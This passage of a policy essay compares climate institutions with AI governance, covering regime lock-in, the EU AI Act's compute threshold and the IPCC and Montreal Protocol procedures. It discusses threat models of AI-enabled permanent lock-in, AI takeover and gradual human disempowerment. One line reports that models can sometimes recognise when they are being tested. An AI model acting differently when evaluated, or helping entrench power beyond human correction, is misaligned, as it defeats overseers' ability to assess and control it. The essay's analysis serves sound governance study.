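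This candidate resembles Kokotajlo's example of weak AI systems that have become too profitable to restrain, and nobody has proposed a convincing threshold for it. Statisticians could track the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of official decisions that AI makes, but neither figure shows when voters would become unable to reverse the trend. People could still choose to end an ordinary dependence on AI suppliers, although doing so would be expensive. The loss Kulveit and colleagues fear begins when people no longer have the power to make that choice.

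Kokotajlo allows that people may lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that the process may already have started. That makes the idea hard to disprove, which is a weakness. But a slow process gives people time to respond, for example by spreading ownership of AI companies more widely or by reserving certain decisions for humans. The effect of those measures would depend on whether people adopt them while they still have bargaining power.

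### Rule that doesn't wear out

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what would happen if a government used very capable AI to keep itself in power. Past regimes have ended because rulers died, successors had different goals, soldiers refused orders or other countries invaded. AI could remove most of these causes. AI developers could store a regime's goals digitally, and AI systems loyal to those goals could interpret and enforce them without growing old.

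Copying errors would not necessarily change the goals over time. If each of three copies had a 1% chance of containing an error in the same place, and the system used the version that most copies shared, the chance of a wrong result would fall to about 1 in 3,400. More copies and regular repairs would reduce it further. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it could defend itself against outsiders.

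A regime that relied on AI would pass the point of no return when no remaining group could overthrow it. Outsiders might see some signs of this coming, such as AI replacing soldiers and police, but the regime could hide how reliable its machines were. The effects would follow soon after, because the regime would already be in power, and they would last longer than the Greenland ice sheet takes to melt.

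The argument requires AI that reliably does what its owners want, so making AI obedient would increase this danger while reducing the danger of a takeover by AI itself. Finnveden and colleagues show why such a system could last once it existed, but their argument is little evidence of how likely anyone is to build one. Rival states would have strong reasons to stop a government from doing so.

### Using the climate idea for AI

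The comparison with tipping points is useful because in both fields harm can become unavoidable before it is visible. On the day a company publishes a dangerous model, hospitals and power grids still work as usual. Burtsev's loop can start to amplify itself while benchmark scores continue on their old trend. A government that waits for damage before acting may be too late to use the measures that would have worked.

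The comparison is much less useful for setting limits, because AI has no agreed counterpart to the recovery time and peak warming in the climate rule for safe overshoot. The closest thing to an equation for AI is Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which covers acceleration but not the loss of control.

AI development also depends directly on how people respond to forecasts, whereas people affect Greenland's ice mainly by changing the temperature. If METR announced that AI research had become self-sustaining, some governments might restrict it and others might race to get ahead. Those responses could move the point of no return in either direction, so publishing a forecast of its date might make the forecast wrong.

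As with corals and ice sheets, knowing that AI has passed a threshold doesn't show how soon the consequences will follow. They could come within days of a dangerous model's release, while a gradual loss of human influence could take decades. A government that knew only that it had passed "an AI tipping point" would not know whether to order an emergency shutdown or rewrite its tax law.

The reader who raised the falling ball also argued that a pessimist should think most of the point of no return has already passed, since people had already missed many chances to steer AI. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from whatever influence people have left now. On that definition, planners do not need a single date and can ask which options each decision would close. For example, a company about to publish a model's parameters knows beforehand that it will not be able to take them back.

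## Why climate policy is put off and why AI law falls behind

Climate policy tends to come too late mainly because governments keep postponing work they already know they have to do. The main problem for AI law is that the technology can change before a law takes effect. Binding future governments to a policy is a good answer to postponement, but on AI it may leave them enforcing rules for a technology that companies no longer use.

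### Plans that look worse when the bill arrives

Time inconsistency is the tendency to abandon a long-term plan when the time comes to make the sacrifices it requires, even without any relevant new information. In *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009) illustrate it with an exercise programme. A woman may rightly believe that the whole programme will improve her health. But skipping one session in the snow hardly affects her health and makes her evening more pleasant, and the same is true of the next session. If she judges each session separately, she may never exercise.

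Suppose, for example, that a government counts immediate costs and benefits in full, but later ones at only 60% of their value. Cutting emissions in 2030 would cost £10 billion and prevent £15 billion of damage in later decades. In 2026 both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the government counts them as £6 billion and £9 billion, and announces the cuts. In 2030 the cost counts in full, at £10 billion, while the benefit still counts as £9 billion, so the government postpones the cuts to 2034. In 2034 it will have the same reason to postpone them again.

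Hovi and colleagues accept that a government may be acting sensibly when it revises its policy because of new information. In the example, however, only the date changed between 2026 and 2030.

People who expect a government to break a promise act on that expectation in advance. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in 1977 with the example of inflation. A government may promise low inflation so that workers will accept small pay rises. Once they have, it can reduce unemployment for a while by allowing more inflation. Workers who foresee this will demand higher pay from the start. Similarly, if a government announces a high carbon price for 2035, a steelmaker that doubts the promise won't build a cleaner plant. The high price will then hurt more in 2035 because industry hasn't prepared, which makes the government more likely to drop it.

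Hovi and colleagues argue that even a single world government would face this problem. Real governments also have to win elections and can't force each other to keep treaties. Voters often support an emissions target more than they support the measures needed to reach it. The costs tend to fall on particular industries, which fight the measures harder than the general public defends them.

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, call climate change "super wicked" because it combines four difficulties: time is running out, the people trying to solve the problem also cause it, no central authority can impose a solution, and people irrationally discount the future. The shortage of time separates climate change from most political disputes. Campaigners for universal health care in the United States failed in 1993 and tried again under President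 Obama. Climate campaigners can also try again, but the CO2 emitted in the meantime stays in the air.

They compare governments to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she knows she will crave them. They recommend policies that "constrain our future selves" by starting with a small group, winning supporters who will defend them, and then expanding. They expect laws that demand immediate change from everyone to fail in the legislature or provoke a backlash. This advice conflicts with the view that AI policy must be strict from the start.

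Carney (2015) offered a different explanation in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England. He argued that the worst damage from climate change will come after the period that today's decision-makers are responsible for. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about a decade ahead when they assess financial stability. Business and political cycles also end before the worst damage arrives. Carney warned that by the time climate change threatens financial stability, "it may already be too late".

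### The UK's attempt to bind itself

The UK's *Climate Change Act 2008* makes postponement harder by dividing a distant target into a series of nearer ones. It originally required the government to cut net emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, and since June 2019 it has required a 100% cut. It also requires a "carbon budget" for every five-year period, which is a legal limit on the UK's emissions, distinct from the world's remaining carbon budget. The government must set each limit by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period begins. According to the Act's official notes, this gives at least eleven and a half years' notice, to provide certainty in the medium term.

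People tend to discount the future, and the long notice makes this useful. MPs find it easier to agree to a budget whose costs are more than a decade away, and the limit is already law by the time those costs fall due.

Ministers can change the 2050 percentage mainly when significant developments in climate science, or in European or international law or policy, justify it. High energy bills alone are not enough. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, advises on each budget, and ministers must publish their reasons if they choose a different level. They must also prepare policies to meet the budgets. In 2022 and again in 2024, campaigners persuaded the High Court that the government's plans were unlawful.

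The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reports that the UK met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on track to meet the fourth. UK emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 407 million tonnes of CO2, half their 1990 level. The committee published these findings on 24 June 2026, the day Carbon Brief reported that Parliament would vote on the seventh budget, six days before the legal deadline. Holder (2026) reports in *'A decisive moment'* that MPs approved it by a comfortable majority, with the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed.

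The Act was not the only cause of this. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, where power companies had other reasons to give up coal, including the falling price of renewables. The government set the fourth and fifth budgets before it adopted the target of net zero by 2050, so meeting them is not enough to put the UK on course for that target.

The next stage looks much harder. Under the Paris Agreement, the UK has promised to cut emissions by at least 68% from their 1990 level by 2030, to 291 million tonnes. The committee estimates that the plans it considers credible, or only somewhat risky, would cut them to 356 million. There is no plan for 17% of the cuts needed. The government's latest plan also projects slower cuts in transport and buildings than the previous government's plan did. It relies on a rapid expansion in the 2030s of machines and other engineered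 methods that remove CO2, without a detailed explanation of how that would happen.

Hovi and colleagues welcomed the committee in 2009 but warned that governments might still leave some of the major cuts until the end. The record partly supports their warning. The Act has kept successive governments committed to the target but hasn't stopped them from postponing difficult work.

The Climate Change Act also cannot prevent its own repeal, because a new Parliament can undo an earlier one's decisions. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, said her party would repeal it if it won a majority at the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). The UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a repeal motion from a Conservative MP for 2 September. Such motions rarely become law, but this one shows how far the party has moved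 since 2019, when a Conservative government adopted the net-zero target. The Act does at least require a party that wants to abandon the target to say so openly and win a vote.

Central banks bind governments more tightly than climate advisory bodies do because they can set interest rates themselves. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviewed 72 articles published since 2009 and found that governments have given experts much less authority over climate policy than over monetary policy. Even the EU has never created an autonomous climate regulator. Parliament gave the UK's Climate Change Committee the power to advise, but not to impose a carbon tax or close a power station.

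### The American reversal

The United States tried to make climate policy last by subsidizing clean technology. Vice President Kamala Harris cast the deciding Senate vote for the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, but in July 2025 her successor, JD Vance, cast the deciding vote for a law that repealed part of it. The tax credit for new electric cars, which was due to run until 2032, ended on 30 September 2025. To qualify for their tax credits, most new wind and solar projects had to start construction by early July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. Congress kept support for nuclear power and battery storage for longer.

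The law had features that should have made it last. Its tax credits brought clear benefits to particular groups and spread the costs widely, and Hovi and colleagues argue that governments find such measures easiest to adopt. On Levin and colleagues' account, the companies and workers who benefited should then have defended the law. Some did, and several Republicans whose districts had gained factories asked their leaders to keep credits, but most of those Republicans still voted for the repeal.

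Sprinz and Tørstad name the United States and Australia as examples of time-inconsistent behaviour. The American case doesn't fit the definition perfectly. No Republican in Congress had voted for the 2022 law, so a change of party control explains the repeal better than a change of mind does. But Congress hadn't learned that climate change was less dangerous, and either way, a carmaker that had planned a factory around a credit lasting until 2032 has reason to trust the next promise less.

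The British law may have lasted longer because almost every MP supported it in 2008, as well as because of its budgets and committee. Two countries are too few to separate the effects of legal design and cross-party support. The loss of that support is now the main threat to the British law as well.

### How AI changed while the EU wrote its AI Act

Carney's explanation hardly applies to AI. If the people who expect catastrophic harm within a few years are right, many of today's ministers and chief executives would still be in office and would have to deal with it themselves, so a distant horizon can't be the main reason AI law is late.

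Legal scholars instead describe the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) uses the EU's AI Act as an example.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Legislators negotiate duties for general-purpose models |
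| March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing most duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. A system that screened job applicants was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter faced almost none. The model behind ChatGPT did not fit this scheme because it can screen applicants, filter spam and do thousands of other things. Legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models midway through the process.

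They could do so only because the Act wasn't finished. Reuel and Undheim argue that if such models had taken off after it became law, the Act might have been largely ineffective at regulating them. If the EU had worked faster and finished the law in the summer of 2022, it would therefore have been worse prepared for ChatGPT. Writing laws faster doesn't help if legislators choose the wrong thing to regulate.

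More than five years passed between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the start of powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would have doubled about nine times in that period, a roughly 500-fold increase that turns a one-minute task into one of eight and a half hours. Human-induced warming rose by about 0.14°C over the same period. A climate law that took as long to write would still have applied to the same gases, and a tonne of CO2 would have had about the same effect.

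The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes the same mismatch, with the best AI systems improving significantly from month to month while major legislation usually takes years. Its "evidence dilemma", between acting too early and waiting too long, closely resembles Collingridge's.

### Why a computing threshold ages

The EU AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training to identify the general-purpose models most likely to be dangerous. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which is probably about as many as GPT-4 took. Developers can estimate this number before they train a model, so the rule can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

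The threshold becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations in August 2026 to match a model that needed 10²⁵ two years earlier. The new model would fall far below the threshold. At the tenfold rate they also mention, it would need only a hundredth of the original computation.

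Bengio and colleagues also point out that a threshold for training computation doesn't count the computation a model does while it works on an answer, which developers can now increase to improve its results. Reuel and Undheim expect some developers to stay just below the threshold by splitting a model into several products.

The threshold can also cover too many models. As companies spend more on computing, a threshold that once singled out GPT-4 will include models that are ordinary for their time. Raising it would exclude those models, but it would also exclude more of the efficient ones.

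The final text of the Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, without a new law, contrary to Reuel and Undheim's claim that the Act has no provision for updating it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These powers should reduce the problem if officials have enough information and staff to use them.

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues asked 29 European experts about the future of AI law (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). The experts broadly agreed that whether AI law stays relevant will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Few participants came from industry, and the survey took place before the Act applied to anyone. The experts' conclusion fits the threshold well, since an active regulator could keep the threshold up to date. It doesn't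 fit the 2021 proposal, which contained no duties for general-purpose models, so even a well-funded regulator would have had none to enforce.

### The postponed high-risk duties

Most duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready.

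This delay looks more like time inconsistency than the pacing problem. The EU agreed to the duties when they were two years away, and the Commission moved to postpone them when companies were about to face the costs of complying. Ojanen and colleagues describe the package as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, since companies can't easily follow unfinished technical requirements. But they were not evidence that an unfair hiring system would do less harm than legislators had thought in 2024.

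AI law can therefore be put off and fall behind at the same time, and a government needs to know which problem it is facing. If the EU had postponed the duties because hiring software had changed so much that the required tests no longer detected bias, it would have been correcting an outdated rule.

### Governments that acted within weeks

Some governments have acted on AI much faster than the EU did. At the end of March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. China's rules for public generative AI services were in force by August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

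The United States acted faster still in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, after about a third of the average time between record-setting models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but had stated that it did not require licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

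These cases show that the pacing problem arises mainly when governments have to write new legislation. Italian and American officials could act quickly because they already had broad powers over personal data and exports, respectively. China's regulators, unlike the EU's, did not have to negotiate with an elected parliament and 27 member states.

Fast action has drawbacks, though. When officials issue an order to one company, its competitors still don't know what they have to do themselves. A power meant for another purpose may also cover only part of the danger. Export controls, for example, are a natural way to keep technology from foreigners but a poor way to specify which safety tests a model should pass. And an order that officials can issue in a day is also easy to withdraw, so it gives developers little reason to plan for stricter rules in five years' time.

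### Remedies for each failure

Governments can't solve the pacing problem just by acting faster, because they also lack information and staff. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, note that developers know more about their technology than officials do, pay much higher salaries and often lobby against change. They compare the problem to late nineteenth-century New York, where people died after companies strung unregulated electric power lines across the city.

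Hovi and colleagues suggest three ways to overcome time inconsistency: remove the option of turning back, adopt a fixed rule, or choose not to learn about attractive short-term alternatives. The table compares these with other remedies, including the flexible rules that Reuel and Undheim recommend.

| Remedy | Effect on postponement | Effect when AI outpaces the law |
|---|---|---|
| Make turning back expensive | Helps, for example once companies have built clean power plants | Risky, because a safeguard may stop working |
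| Fix a numerical limit years ahead | Helps, because the limit is already law when costs fall due | Harmful if the number no longer measures the danger |
| Avoid looking for new options | May help a government keep to its plan | Dangerous, because the government may miss new capabilities |
| Let a regulator change thresholds and definitions | Can make it easier to weaken a rule quietly | Helps, if the regulator has good information |
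| Give officials broad emergency powers | Little help | Helps for weeks, but sets no lasting standard |

A British-style carbon budget, set eleven and a half years ahead, would work badly as a model for AI thresholds. On that schedule, to be able to enforce its computing threshold in August 2026, the EU would have had to choose the number in early 2015, before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

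The British rule that ministers can change the climate target only after significant scientific developments would not solve this problem for AI. The condition restrains ministers on climate because the science changes slowly. Significant developments in AI come every few months, so a government that wanted to weaken a rule would always have an excuse.

Flexible AI rules therefore need some protection against time inconsistency too. Legislators could write the basic duty into law, for example by requiring every developer of a frontier model to let outsiders test it before release. They could let a regulator decide which models count as frontier models and which tests to use, with a deadline for each review and a requirement to publish its reasons. The regulator could replace an outdated test within weeks, but a government could abolish testing only if the legislature voted for it.

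## Which climate institutions depend on slow change

A scheduled review of a rule helps only if it happens before the subject has changed too much. Climate institutions run on cycles of one to twelve years, which suits a planet that warms by about 0.03°C a year. If the tasks AI models can complete keep doubling in length every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they will be ten times as long in a year. At METR's original seven-month pace, that would take almost two years. Most climate cycles are long enough for at least one such tenfold increase. How much damage such an increase would do depends on what each institution assumes will stay the same.

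### The IPCC's long assessments

The IPCC completed its first assessment in August 1990, 21 months after its first session in November 1988. Every completed cycle since has been longer than the one before, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's timetable. The sixth, which ended in March 2023, took seven years and five months, partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic and an unusually large number of extra reports. The seventh began in July 2023 and should end in 2029.

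Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), experts meet to draft an outline, which governments must agree to. Selected authors then write a first draft from published research. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it, governments and experts get at least eight weeks for the second draft, and governments get at least another eight to review the summary. These reviews add up to only about five months. Much of the remaining time goes on choosing authors, assessing the research and writing three large volumes, on physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. The authors also need a cut-off date for new papers.

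Governments "accept" the full volumes without debating each sentence, but they approve the summaries line by line. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the last synthesis report, and that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that succeeded in weakening its message. But having approved the text, governments find it harder to dispute the findings later. Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors could push back in later UN talks when countries questioned how far their pledges fell short.

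Line-by-line approval takes only a week of the IPCC's seven-year cycle. The greater problem for a fast-changing subject is that the outline and evidence have to stay relevant until publication. They did in the sixth cycle because human-induced warming rose by only about 0.2°C during it. An AI panel on the same timetable would have started in October 2015, before researchers had introduced the transformer, and finished four months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of its report would have been about systems that few people still cared about.

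### Decisions by consensus

Countries in the UN climate convention meet every year. They have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no country formally objects. This keeps almost every government in the process, because none has to fear being outvoted.

The IPCC also needs consensus, and its governments have been unable to agree since January 2024 on when to publish the next three volumes. Many countries want all three in 2028, in time for a UN review of climate progress that ends that November. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, among the most vocal supporters of a later date, argue that developing countries need more time to prepare and review the reports. A later cut-off date for research would also help researchers in poorer countries, who find it harder to publish in journals. Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva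 sees obstruction by some countries, but also legitimate concerns about inclusion.

By October the governments had narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives dates for the last of the three volumes that range from September 2028 to July 2029. Governments have argued over the timetable for almost three years, and the remaining options differ by at most ten months. On 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027, which lets work continue, but postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the volume on physical science, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

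Consensus works best when waiting another year does little harm. That is doubtful even for the climate, since emissions in 2026 will probably use up a third of the carbon budget for 1.5°C that remained at the start of the year. If an annual conference on AI failed to reach agreement, models could be completing tasks ten times as long by the next one. Meeting more often would help only partly, because a single country could still block agreement at every meeting.

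### Five-year pledges and targets for the next decade

Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own emissions pledges and renew them every five years. Between rounds, they hold a global stocktake, a review of their collective progress. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 and informed pledges due in 2025, which set targets for 2035. The second began in November 2026 with collecting information. A technical assessment will run from June 2027 to June 2028, and governments will then negotiate the conclusions until November 2028.

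A scientific finding can take fourteen years to pass through this system. The IPCC published its latest volume on physical science in August 2021, in time for the 2023 stocktake and the 2025 pledges, and the targets in those pledges fall due in 2035. The five years between pledges give ministries time to consult industries and write plans, and the ten years to a target give companies time to replace power plants and vehicles. The UK sets its carbon budgets even further ahead.

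Targets like these assume that a tonne of CO2 will do about as much harm in the target year as it does now. If a tonne emitted in 2035 caused ten times as much warming as one emitted in 2025, every country could meet its target and the result would still be a disaster. A limit on training computation has almost the same problem, because training keeps getting more efficient, so a limit set now for 2035 would probably restrict the wrong models.

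Renewing pledges is easier to speed up, because each country or company can change its own pledge without asking the others. AI companies already do something similar. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their best models, according to Bengio and colleagues. An independent body could carry out a stocktake of those frameworks every few months if it had the access and staff. Like the climate stocktake, this one could show that pledges are too weak but couldn't make anyone strengthen them.

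### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The Montreal Protocol has a faster way to tighten limits. Soon after governments signed it in 1987, new research confirmed that the chemicals it covered were destroying ozone. Talbot writes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty needed changes "with the ink still wet", but the drafters had foreseen the need for flexibility. A clause in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has required the parties to assess the controls at least every four years since 1990.

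After an assessment, they can adjust how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when they must cut it. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the steps:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other countries.
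4. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

Adjustments take effect without any country having to ratify them. The parties adopted adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and these came into force for all parties on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). They also used the procedure in 1990, 1992 and 1997.

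The possibility of a vote probably makes consensus easier to reach, because a country that refuses to compromise may be outvoted. But an adjustment can't add a new chemical to the treaty. That takes a slower procedure, usually an amendment that countries have to ratify. In 1997 the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. The adjustments could take effect after the usual six months' notice, while the amendment could not take effect before January 1999, and then only if at least twenty parties had ratified it, according to a United Nations notice.

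An AI treaty could use the same device, but it would have to define the models it covers broadly from the start. The general-purpose models that disrupted the EU's draft AI Act were more like a new chemical than a larger quantity of an old one, so a power to adjust existing limits would not have been enough. The periods would also have to be shorter. Six months' notice plus the eight months the Vienna adjustments took is fourteen months, and a tenfold change at METR's November pace takes less time than that. The procedure doesn't depend on periods that long, although governments would still need some time to change their own rules.

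Voting is a harder problem than timing. The ozone treaty's double majority protects both developed and developing countries, and each group has many members. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models. If an AI treaty required a majority of the countries where those companies are based, both countries would have to agree, so each would have a veto. Without that requirement, both might refuse to join.

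### Yearly climate indicators

Climate scientists have also found the IPCC's cycle too slow for some purposes. Forster and colleagues started their yearly indicators in 2023, just after the sixth assessment ended, because the climate was changing quickly and policymakers needed current figures between assessments. Their fourth update, with data up to 2025, came out in June 2026. The next IPCC volume on physical science will probably not appear until spring 2028.

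They can work this fast because they don't start again each year. They take the methods that the IPCC assessed in its last report, add new data from more than 40 datasets, and change a method only where new data or an important improvement justifies it. The update covers twelve sets of indicators, from emissions to sea level, but it doesn't try to match the breadth of an IPCC report. They also don't consider fundamentally different approaches, so they leave the large scientific disagreements for the next full assessment.

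This division of labour depends on methods lasting longer than the data. A method for estimating human-induced warming can still be sound after seven years, even if the estimate is out of date within one. Methods for testing AI have needed revision sooner. METR had to add longer tasks twice in 2026 alone. A yearly AI index would need a budget for new tests as well as new measurements, and for running old and new tests side by side to keep the results comparable.

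### The tempo of AI assessments

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came first, followed by the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions, and the first, in 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a combined draft. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it. The new edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier and complement the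 UN's work. They don't cite speed as a reason, but a narrower report is easier to rewrite every year.

The mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI sets a yearly schedule. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for three-year member terms, one summary report a year, shorter briefs on particular subjects when needed, and up to two updates a year to the Assembly. The panel presents its report at an annual two-day meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly adopted these terms without a vote, eleven months after deciding to create the panel. Consensus therefore doesn't always take years, though this panel has no authority to tell governments what to do.

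The panel published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. The United Nations (2026) called the panel a body "designed to move with the technology", but two statements in the preliminary report were out of date within five months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks and expected AI agents to complete tasks of days or weeks "soon". METR's November update superseded both statements. The panel was right about the direction of change, which may matter more to a legislator than the exact figure.

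| | Time between main reports | Review | Breadth | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 5 to 8 years | Two full drafts, with at least 14 weeks for comments | Climate science, impacts and mitigation | Approve the summaries line by line |
| Yearly climate indicators | 1 year | Scientific journal | Twelve sets of indicators | None |
| International AI Safety Report | About 1 year | Specialists, then one combined draft | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Nominees comment |
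| UN panel on AI | 1 year | Mandate requires no outside review round | Seven domains, none of them military | Appoint the members and discuss the report |

Government endorsement is the main thing the AI reports give up. The Safety Report carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom has to agree with every point, and the report doesn't represent the UN's views either. Governments can therefore still say they never agreed to the findings, even though Guterres said at the UN report's launch that "we can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026).

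Governments could endorse a few findings without slowing the process much. The IPCC took only a week to approve a summary of a very large body of work, so delegates could probably approve two pages of AI findings in a day or two. The findings would need to be likely to last, such as that models can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them. Any country could still block a sentence, which is a good reason to leave control of the full report with its authors.

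### Institutions sorted by pace

| Institution | What has to stay the same | At AI's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Full IPCC cycle | The right questions and the relevant evidence, for years | Fails |
| Limits set by consensus at annual conferences | The cost of waiting another year | Fails |
| Numerical targets a decade ahead | The harm done by each unit | Fails |
| Pledges and stocktakes | What a pledge covers, until the next round | Works if shortened |
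| Montreal-style adjustments | The list of what the treaty covers | Works if shortened and broadly defined |
| Yearly indicators | The method of measurement | Works if researchers keep renewing the tests |
| Goals that name an outcome to avoid | What people want to prevent | Doesn't depend on pace |
| Rules for honest assessment | Nothing about the technology | Doesn't depend on pace |

The Paris Agreement's temperature limits define an outcome to avoid, and governments still use them eleven years later, though they have changed their emissions pledges several times. Governments could similarly agree that no company may release a model that would enable a beginner to make a biological weapon. Testers would need new methods for each generation of models and would argue about borderline cases, but the goal would still apply.

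The IPCC's rules for honest assessment are easier to copy than its reports. Authors must use standard wording for how certain they are and identify opposing views that have significant scientific support. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check which objections the authors rejected and why. An AI panel could follow the same rules for a six-page brief that it wrote in a month.

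## Whether society can adapt to AI as it adapts to warming

A quick brief on a new AI danger is useful only if hospitals, banks and ministries have time to act on it. Climate policy divides such action into mitigation, which reduces the cause of a harm (for example, by cutting emissions), and adaptation, which reduces the damage from changes that mitigation doesn't prevent.

### Flood defence in London

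Governments can work on mitigation and adaptation at the same time because climate damage grows with warming. A city needs a lower sea wall at 2°C than at 3°C, so cutting emissions makes adaptation cheaper, and the wall is still worth having if the cuts fall short. Cities also have time to build. At the present rate of 3.9 millimetres a year, the sea would rise about four centimetres during a ten-year delay.

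London needed decades to build its flood barrier. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea over the defences of eastern England, killing 307 people there and more than 1,800 in the Netherlands. Central London narrowly escaped. Within a year or so, a government committee was considering a barrier across the Thames, but shipping interests wanted an opening wide enough for large vessels, and designs that allowed one were very expensive. In 1967 the mathematician Hermann Bondi reviewed the question for the government and recommended building a barrier. Parliament authorised it in 1972, and it was ready in 1982, 29 years after the flood. At the average rate since 1901, the world's seas would have risen about five centimetres in that time, so the delay left London exposed but didn't make the design obsolete.

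In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century. Its planners did not know how far the sea would rise, so they worked mainly with about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case at once would probably have wasted a lot of money, so they set out several sequences of measures, such as raising the river walls, making room for floodwater, and improving or replacing the barrier. They estimated how much sea-level rise each sequence could cope with. The agency monitors the sea level, storm surge heights and the condition of the walls to see which sequence London will need.

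The plan's decision points follow from a subtraction:

latest decision date = date the new defence is needed − time to plan and build it

The agency expects to need a new or upgraded barrier by 2070 and allows 30 years for it, so it has to choose by 2040. If the sea rises faster than expected, both dates will come sooner. A 2023 review already moved the deadline for raising the walls upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, which still left the agency 27 years.

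### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the climate distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI. The counterpart to mitigation is changing what AI systems can do or who can use them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation takes the models and their spread as given and changes the rest of society so that they do less damage. The paper argues that people worried about the most advanced AI have concentrated on the models and neglected adaptation. For comparison, it cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, though that estimate covers only money that richer countries provide or raise for poorer ones.

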